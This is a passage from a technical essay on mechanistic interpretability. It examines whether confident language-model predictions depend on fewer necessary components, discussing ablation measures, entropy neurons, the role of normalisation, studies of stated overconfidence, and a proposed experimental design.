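| Dominant feature | 9, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 99.98% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| More supporters | 3, 2 and seven 1s | 6.5 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

All three confident predictions have fewer individually necessary features than the close prediction, but for different reasons. When the competing answer is weak, removing any single feature doesn't change the prediction because the remaining features are still enough. When one feature dominates, the prediction depends almost entirely on that feature (the 9), and removing it flips the answer despite a probability of 99.98 percent. Having fewer necessary features can therefore mean that a prediction has more redundancy or that its support is more concentrated.

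Joint ablation distinguishes a weak rival from a dominant feature. Removing the two largest features together doesn't change the answer when the rival is weak, but flips it when one feature dominates. The size of the carrying set is less informative. The set has five features when the rival is weak and eight when more features support the answer, although both predictions have the same margin and take three removals to flip.

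A small carrying set doesn't guarantee that any feature is individually necessary, either. If the rival to the dominant feature's answer had a push of 1.5 instead of 2.5, the margin would be 9.5, and removing the feature with a push of 9 wouldn't change the answer. The carrying set would still have two members.

The carrying set can also include features that don't affect confidence and miss features that do. A feature that adds 4 to the logits for both "Mary" and "John" may rank near the top of the carrying set for "Mary", but removing it leaves the gap between the names unchanged. A feature that only lowers the logit for "John" by 2 can't enter the carrying set because it doesn't change the logit for "Mary", but removing it reduces the gap by 2.

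These patterns need not hold when effects aren't additive. A highly confident prediction can have many individually necessary components if they all lie on one path. For example, suppose four components work in series to supply all 8 of the predicted token's logits, so removing any one removes all 8. If a competing token has 2.5 logits, all four components are individually necessary, even though the model is 99.6 percent confident.

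### Why probability makes confident predictions look robust

The examples so far count a feature as necessary if removing it changes the token. Researchers who instead look for a drop in probability will get different counts. This table shows what happens when they remove one of the original five features from the close call or from the prediction with a weak rival:

| Feature removed | Fall in margin, both predictions | Fall in probability, close call | Fall in probability, weak rival |
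|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 | 3 logits | 63.5 points | 7.2 points |
| The 2 | 2 logits | 44.0 points | 2.5 points |
| One of the 1s | 1 logit | 19.5 points | 0.7 points |

Suppose we call a feature necessary if removing it lowers the probability by at least 10 percentage points. All five features are necessary when the competing answer is almost as likely, but none are when the prediction is confident. The features are identical in both cases and each contributes the same amount, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the confident prediction uses different or more redundant features.

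The number of necessary features may depend on confidence because softmax flattens out near probabilities of 0 and 1. With two tokens, a small change in the margin (the difference between their logits) changes the probability p by about p × (1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.149 at 82 percent and 0.004 at 99.6 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. They prefer to measure the logit difference because each component adds to the residual stream, so it can easily change this difference by a fixed amount, but not the probability.

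The choice of measure also affects results in real experiments. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced activations in groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. When they altered the prompt by adding noise, their score for the relative importance of the subject's last token was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. When they altered it another way, the scores were 4.33 and 1.22.

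Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't solve the problem. Removing one of the 1s lowers the log-probability by 0.27 in the close call and by 0.007 against the weak rival. The log-odds are a better choice:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the other logits stay the same, removing a contribution of 1 from the answer's logit lowers its log-odds by exactly 1, regardless of the model's confidence or the number of rival answers.

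Any threshold still involves a choice about what counts as necessary. If a feature must lower the margin by at least 1 logit, all five features qualify in both predictions. If it must lower the margin by at least a quarter of its original value, all five qualify in the close call, but only the two that lower it by 3 and 2 logits qualify against the weak rival. A fixed number of logits suits testing whether the features' pushes have changed, while a share of the margin is better for measuring how much the prediction depends on them.

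Counting changed tokens avoids the flattening, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this measure can miss real contributors or make one of many seem like the only one that matters.

### Changing confidence without changing the token

So far, confidence has varied with the margin between two tokens, but it can also vary while every feature count stays the same. Suppose the five features together still push for the answer with a strength of 8, but a hundred other tokens, instead of one, each have a push of 2.5. The margin is still 5.5 and the smallest flip set still has three members, but the answer's probability falls from 99.6 to 71 percent.

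Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number also changes confidence without changing their order. Users can do this through a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 2, a margin of 5.5 becomes 2.75, and if there are only two tokens, the answer's probability falls to 94 percent. Temperature doesn't change any component of the model, so the same features are needed to keep the answer on top.

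Language models also contain neurons with a similar effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which other researchers had discovered. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, and is zero when one token receives all of it. Entropy neurons change the entropy a good deal but rarely the predicted token.

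### How entropy neurons work

In the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues identified six "entropy neurons" that write unusually large vectors but have almost the same direct effect on every logit. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably useful. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues call these dimensions its effective null space, and they found that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively there.

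The vectors still make the stream larger, and the final normalisation divides by the stream's size. Suppose the stream has a size of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of size 4 at right angles to it. The new size is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5. The model divides by 5 instead of 3, so every logit shrinks to 60 percent of its previous value.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
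| Features' pushes | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Rival's push | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Probability | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Individually necessary | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flip set | 3 | 3 |
| Carrying set | 5 | 5 |

The neuron scales the pushes and the margin equally, so the three counts don't change even though the chance of a token other than the answer rises almost ninefold. Differences in confidence that come from entropy neurons should therefore weaken any relationship between confidence and these counts.

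Under a fixed probability threshold, the neuron would still affect whether the feature counts as necessary. Removing the 3 lowers the probability by 7.2 points without the neuron and by 14.7 points with it, assuming the stream's size stays the same. The feature would therefore pass a 10-point threshold only with the neuron, even though the answer is no easier to flip.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once holding its scale fixed. They measured the effect on the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the actual next token poorly. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but made it much smaller for the entropy neurons, so most of the entropy neurons' effect came from normalisation. They found similar neurons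 in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

These neurons are easy to miss when ranking components by their contributions to a logit, because their own contributions are close to zero. They also don't count as individually necessary when removing them leaves the predicted token unchanged, but they may still be necessary for the model's level of uncertainty.

### A neuron that hedges

Stolfo and colleagues observed this when they had GPT-2 small read sequences of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could usually predict the next token with high confidence by finding what came next in the first copy. They then capped the activation of one entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, at its average from the first copy. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

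The neuron seems to act as a hedge. It makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the loss when the model is confident and wrong. For example, in a text that misspells "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy", the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron activates there and limits the loss.

The components that help choose the token also influence this neuron. Induction heads find the earlier copy of a sequence and promote the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important induction head to attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's activation fell considerably. Doing the same to three induction heads brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. Disabling an induction head can therefore weaken the support for a token and also reduce the hedging, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in confidence comes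 from the lost support.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's predictions toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Unlike uniform scaling, it can change the gap between two tokens. If a rival token is 100 times as common as the answer, adding 0.2 times the log frequency to each logit reduces the answer's margin by 0.9. A token frequency neuron can therefore affect both the model's confidence and which features are necessary.

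### Removing normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by gradually replacing the normalisation steps in GPT-2 models, so that the models divide by a fixed number instead of the stream's current size. They trained the altered models further to adapt to the change, and gave control models the same number of training steps with normalisation left in place.

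In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 percent. The effect was smaller in the control model. In the model without normalisation, neither measure changed noticeably, although the same three neurons still had large output weights and wrote mostly to the effective null space. This is strong evidence that the neurons' effect on entropy depends on normalisation in GPT-2 medium.

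The same experiment shows how much normalisation can distort contributions to a logit. In GPT-2 small, estimating an attention head's direct effect from the intact run, with the scale held fixed, gave an average error of 49 percent of the average effect, compared with zero without normalisation. Carrying sets rely on this kind of fixed-scale estimate.

The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the change in behaviour. In the small control model, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons reproduced the entropy of the model without normalisation, but a 2 percent difference in loss remained. Baroni and colleagues report that disabling the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect on confidence than in smaller models, so the results may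 not apply to every model.

### Is confidence set only in the last layer?

Entropy neurons can be harder to identify in newer models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that those in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, while those in GPT-2 have larger ones. It therefore selected neurons by how little they change the gaps between logits and how much of their output falls in the effective null space.

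*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The versions before and after post-training had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain the change. But the same neuron could be more active in one version than in the other, and comparing weights would not detect this. The researchers also looked only at neurons with large output weights, so they could have missed entropy neurons like those in Llama-3-8B.

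Confidence can also change over several layers. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. In Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew between layers 25 and 28, then shrank by layer 31, while accuracy changed little. So the last few layers can adjust the model's confidence after its answers are mostly fixed, although individual answers could still change while average accuracy stays stable.

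Joshi and colleagues also found that small changes along one direction in the residual stream brought confidence closer to accuracy without making the answers less accurate. They regard this as weak evidence that components across several layers help regulate confidence. If so, a model could need a component to reach 95 percent confidence instead of 80 percent, even if it would give the same answer without that component.

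## Do confident predictions rest on fewer necessary components?

Oskin found that the circuits for more confident predictions contain fewer components. The trend appears in the model Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture and among the twelve models from other organisations. Oskin calls this count circuit size, which elsewhere in the study means the size of the carrying set, so the result doesn't show how many components a prediction needs.

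For the number it needs, we would want the individually necessary components and the smallest flip set at each level of confidence. The medians that Oskin gives for the required set (the shortest run of top contributors whose removal changes the token) pool all predictions with a probability of at least 30 percent. A prediction at 35 percent and one at 99 percent count equally. A few traces of single predictions from the same model offer a hint:

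| Predicted word | Probability | Carrying set | Components the prediction can't lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "have" | 33% | 42 | 1 |
| "is" | 37% | 92 | 1 |
| "the" | 42% | 59 | 1 |
| "on" | 46% | 56 | 2 |

Most of these carrying sets are close to the overall median size of 53, but removing one or two components is enough to change the word, compared with a median of 13 for the required set. We would expect this if less confident predictions are easier to overturn. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only four predictions, all below 50 percent, with no confident ones for comparison. Part of the gap may also come from the procedure, since a search that removes the largest direct contributors first could take a long time to reach the layer 1 attention channel on which "have" depends.

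Oskin also removed components one at a time and measured the drop in logits. The average drop was about a third of a logit for components that supplied less than 5 percent of the push toward a token, about 0.8 for those that supplied 5 to 15 percent, and more than 2 for those above 15 percent. At 60 percent confidence, the top token's margin over the runner-up can be as small as 0.4 logits, so removing a component in the middle group could change the answer. At 99 percent, the margin is at least 4.6, and removing even a component in the top group would often leave the answer unchanged. This fits the expectation that confident predictions have fewer individually necessary components, unless removals also cause larger drops at higher confidence, which these averages can't tell us.

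### Predictions that never flip

The medians for the required set leave out predictions that never flip, which may be the most confident ones. In one check, 14 of 39 predictions never flipped in the model that Oskin trained, compared with 2 of 33 in GPT-2 and 3 of 32 in Llama-3.2 1B.

Suppose five uncertain predictions flip after 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 removals. Of five confident predictions, one flips after 6 removals, one flips after 8, and three never flip during the search. If we count only the predictions that flip, the median is 7 removals in both groups, so confidence seems to make no difference. If we also include the other three and treat them as needing more removals than the search allowed, the median for the confident group is above the search limit.

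Rough arithmetic suggests that the predictions that survive removing the carrying set are the confident ones. In Oskin's model, a large removal lowers the answer's logit by only about 47 percent of the push removed. The carrying set supplies 90 percent of the net push, so removing it should lower the logit by about 42 percent of the net push. A rival would then overtake the answer only if it had more than 58 percent of the answer's original push.

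Strong competing tokens are common. At positions where Oskin could identify a plausible alternative, that alternative had 63 to 84 percent of the top token's push, depending on the model. Other tokens from the model's top fifty had 43 to 79 percent. An answer should remain the top prediction after the removal mainly when all competing tokens are weak, which is when confidence tends to be high. This estimate ignores the removal's effect on the competing tokens, even though some of the components that support the answer also support them.

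Most of the surviving predictions would change if enough components were removed, because the token embedding alone gives the same answer in only 12 percent of cases. Continuing the search beyond the carrying set would find removals that change these predictions, so fewer confident and uncertain predictions would be lost from the comparison.

### Which tokens is the model confident about?

Confidence varies with the kind of token. A model may be nearly certain that a comma or "the" comes next, but unsure which noun will follow. If common tokens also need fewer components, confident predictions will have smaller carrying sets on average, even if greater confidence in a given token doesn't change the size of its set.

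There is some evidence that predicting common tokens takes fewer components. In Gemma-3 1B, 49 of the 134 sufficient sets that Oskin found had only one member. In a related search on the same model, most of the 37 one-component sets Oskin examined predicted punctuation or function words. When Oskin kept the same component at another position where the model predicted the same token, it produced a full stop in 8 of 12 attempts, and "in", "and" or "a" in 9 of 10. The two comma components never worked at another position, possibly because each depends on a particular word before the comma. This evidence concerns sufficient sets, so it shows only that token type is a plausible explanation for the trend in carrying sets.

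Holding the token fixed gives a different picture. In Oskin's pairs of similar positions, the token that loses at one position wins at the other. These are the median carrying sets for the same tokens in both places:

| Model | Where the token loses | Where it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 60 | 108 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 212 | 251 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 126 | 158 |

The effect has the same direction in two further models that Oskin trained. More components support a token where the model favours it than where it favours another, which is the reverse of the trend across predictions. The two results are compatible, because the model was confident at both positions, including the one where the token lost. But they make it harder to believe that a carrying set shrinks simply because the model comes to favour a token.

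### Certainty in words

A model can assign a 99 percent probability to a hedging word like "might", so the confidence expressed in its text can differ from the probability it assigns to the words.

Mazzaccara and two co-authors studied the difference in Qwen3-4B with short puzzles. A pencil is in the red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for transcoder features in layers 20 to 29 that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed toward the matching words. They then weakened the top 20 features of each kind on stories that the model had answered correctly:

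| Feature strength that remained | Still expressed uncertainty, without uncertainty features | Still expressed certainty, without certainty features |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 39% | 100% |
| 25% | 16% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

Weakening random features had almost no effect in either case. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, that many shared features together support this default, and that a small group of dedicated features overrides it to express uncertainty. When the model wrongly expressed certainty, fewer than half of the uncertainty features were active, and the active ones had about two-thirds of their usual strength. Boosting the top 20 uncertainty features to 2.5 times their strength corrected 32 of 34 such errors.

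The result for uncertainty is strong. Twenty features are jointly necessary for it, although the experiment doesn't show whether one or two of them account for most of the effect. The result for certainty is much less informative. The features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to words such as "is", so finding no effect when they were removed doesn't show that other features compensated. Mazzaccara and colleagues didn't remove the shared features, which supposedly carry certainty, as a group, so the experiment suggests that certainty is redundant but doesn't test it.

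A test would also have to measure the gap between words of certainty and words of possibility, because many of the shared features act on both. One feature in the last layer suppresses words of certainty by 2.83 and words of possibility by 3.44, so most of its effect cancels out when the model chooses between them.

Judged by the combined probability of two words, the model was, if anything, more confident when it expressed uncertainty than when it expressed certainty. Before the researchers weakened any features, "might" and "could" together had a probability of about 94 percent in the uncertain stories, while "is" and "did" together had about 80 percent in the certain ones. The top word's own probability may be lower than these sums. The uncertain answers were the ones that depended on 20 features.

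The two kinds of confidence do coincide when the model rates its own certainty from 1 to 5. It wrongly gave a 5 in 80 percent of the uncertain stories, and in those errors the probability of "5" averaged 95 percent. Tripling the strength of the same 20 uncertainty features moved only 1 of 241 errors below 5. A large margin would explain why so few ratings changed, but this experiment strengthened features that favour another answer rather than removing features that favour "5".

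### Ten components behind an inflated score

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, a study of stated confidence, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compare removing components one at a time with removing the same components together. They asked two chat models with 3 billion parameters factual questions, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. They measured the preference for a high score as the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones.

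For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt, identical except that it contained the right answer. They kept the cases where this substitution sharply lowered the model's preference for high scores, meaning the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. Then they ranked attention heads and MLP layers with EAP-IG and replaced the activations of the top ten with those from the second prompt, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

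For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the preference started at 10.05 logits. The drops from the ten single replacements add up to about 20.3 logits, twice the starting preference. Replacing all ten together lowered it by 8.5. The redundancy ratio is therefore 8.5/20.3, or 0.42, whereas backups would produce a ratio above 1.

The cumulative test supports the same conclusion. In every combination of model and dataset, the first few replacements had most of the effect, and later ones added progressively less. Zhao and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared pathways, which would fit an AND arrangement better than an OR arrangement. A high confidence score can thus depend on a small group of components with little sign of redundancy among them. There may still be redundancy outside the group, since between 21 and 26 percent of the preference remained after the researchers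 removed the 3,000 most important connections.

Several early MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B ranked among the top ten but had no effect when replaced alone. Zhao and colleagues describe them as relays that aren't causal bottlenecks. However, they replaced activations only at the last position, where the two prompts have the same text. The early layers may produce almost the same activations there for both prompts, in which case swapping them changes nothing. These layers could still be necessary at the position of the answer, where the prompts differ.

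A whole MLP layer does far more than a single feature, and the ten components were selected for their effect on the score, so it isn't surprising that intervening on them can remove most of a high score when intervening on 20 features didn't change the prediction of "is". The study covers only overconfident mistakes. Without the same test on low scores, we can't tell whether a model needs more components to report high or low confidence.

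### Can confidence change while the answer stays?

Some features seem to affect a model's confidence more than its answer. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options, so confidence here refers to token probabilities. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain".

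The method tests for confidence and correctness separately. Features that are more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones are "pure uncertainty" features. Features that are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones are "pure incorrectness" features. Those that pass both tests are "confounded". Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features.

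The researchers removed up to five features per layer from each group, one at a time. Removing a single uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so one feature can be necessary for many answers. They then selected the 63 uncertainty features, out of 160 tested, whose individual removal reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. Removing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy, so there is no sign that these features were redundant with one another in supporting accuracy.

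The confounded features gave a more surprising result:

| Removed from Llama | Number removed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 61.9% | 0.824 |
| Features that passed the accuracy and entropy checks | 55 | 63.0% | 0.205 |
| Features that passed the entropy check only | 86 | 51.1% | 0.222 |

Removing matched random features left accuracy at 62.0 percent and entropy at 0.818. Removing either confounded set made the model much more confident, by nearly the same amount, but accuracy rose slightly with one and fell by almost 11 points with the other. The change in confidence after a removal is therefore weak evidence of whether the removed features supported the right answers. Average accuracy can also hide changes, because a newly correct answer offsets a newly wrong one. Patel and colleagues would need to count changed answers to show that the model can do without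 the 55 features.

We can't tell from this whether confident answers need fewer features. Patel and colleagues kept only features that were more active on uncertain or wrong answers, so their search would have missed features that mainly support confident ones. They also averaged the effects over all questions and didn't report how many features each prediction needed.

Confidence and accuracy are harder to separate at the level of whole layers. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) defined confidence in a third way, as a trained probe's estimate, from a model's final activations, of how often the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed attention and MLP layers from eight models and compared the change in the probe's estimate with the change in accuracy.

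When Teplica and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the change in the probe's estimate predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it typically explained only about a third of the variation. They worried that large models survive most single removals, so they also removed random sets of layers, giving each layer a 20 percent chance of being included, and used regression to estimate each layer's effect. The effects on confidence and accuracy were then more correlated than expected by chance in every case but one. The correlation was particularly strong in the Gemma models, which had withstood single removals well.

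A layer contains thousands of features, so this is compatible with Patel and colleagues' separate groups. Zeroing an early or late MLP layer can also stop a model from writing coherent text, which would lower accuracy and might disturb the probe, whatever the layer normally does.

Teplica and colleagues also blanked out the subject of a question and restored the original activations at one location at a time. The probe's estimate usually responded more strongly than the probability of the right answer. If the same holds for ablation, a model could lose much of its confidence before its answer changes. Keeping confidence above 90 percent would then require more components than keeping the same answer.

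### What else changes with confidence?

Hard questions tend to produce uncertain answers, and they may also take more steps. If they use more components as a result, uncertain predictions will appear to need more components even when uncertainty itself has no effect. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty features could partly represent the difficulty or subject of a question. They compared correct answers with other correct answers, but this helps only a little because a model can guess the answer to a hard question correctly.

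Memorised text could distort the comparison in either direction. A model trained on many copies of a famous speech may give the next word a probability close to 100 percent. It might retrieve the word through one narrow path, where several components could be individually necessary, or recognise the passage from many overlapping cues, so that no single component is necessary. A sample of confident predictions that contains many quotations, licence texts and web-page footers could show either pattern, and that pattern might not hold for confident predictions in new text.

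A component that contributes the same values at every position can affect how many components seem necessary. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote large constant values at every position, and the typical carrying set seemed to contain only one or two components. After Oskin subtracted the constant part, the typical set contained 94. Constant contributions like these favour the same tokens in every context, so they could make some tokens appear to need very few components.

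The choice of prompts also matters. Oskin's 30 percent cut-off leaves out the predictions the model is least sure of. Patel and colleagues left out the middle half of their questions, and when they instead divided all the questions at the median, only 39 percent of Llama's uncertainty features kept that label. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested removal only on correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues only on a selected group of wrong ones. Because each study covers a different part of the range, we can't combine them to compare confident and uncertain predictions.

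### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment should measure all three counts on the same predictions. A few hundred predictions would be a reasonable start, divided equally among confidence bands such as 30–50, 50–80, 80–95, 95–99 and above 99 percent. The researchers should fix the bands before they see the data, whereas Yavuz chose the cut-off for the exploratory comparison afterwards.

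Each answer token should appear in several bands. Researchers could do this by editing the prompt to make the same answer more or less likely, for instance by adding a sentence that favours a rival answer. That would control for token frequency and much of the difference in difficulty. They could also search the training data for each passage and analyse memorised text separately.

The three counts would then work as follows:

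1. **Individually necessary components.** Remove every component alone and record the new margin. For GPT-2 small, 500 predictions would take about 23 million runs. That sounds like a lot, but if the removals affect only the last position, the model can reuse its computation for the rest of the prompt.
2. **Smallest flip set.** Remove the component whose loss lowers the margin most, measure the rest again, and repeat until the token changes. Measuring again gives backups a chance to show up. The search should continue past the carrying set, and if it still fails, the result should count as "more than" the number removed instead of disappearing from the median.
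3. **Carrying set.** Calculate it from the intact run, both for the answer's logit and for the margin.

For a subset of predictions, the researchers could test every pair and triple from a short list of promising components to see how often the greedy search misses a smaller flip set.

Researchers should compare each removal with a control that removes the same number of components, chosen to be of the same types, from similar layers and about as active on the prompt. They should report probability as well as margin.

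The hardest part is separating the effect of redundancy from the effect of the margin's size. The researchers could forecast how many removals it takes to change each prediction by adding up the largest single-removal effects until they exceed the margin. In the five-feature example with a margin of 5.5, the forecast is three. If the answer changes after three removals, the margin is enough to explain the number, but if it takes all five, other components must be making up for some of the loss.

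Plotting the difference between the actual and forecast numbers against confidence would show whether confident predictions have backup components that uncertain ones lack. If the components are perfect substitutes, the forecast may never reach the margin. Those predictions should stay in the results as a separate group.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment with transcoder features from at least two dictionaries, in case feature splitting affects confident and uncertain predictions differently. If the relationship with confidence appears for neurons and for the features from each dictionary, it is unlikely to come from how a dictionary divides the activations.
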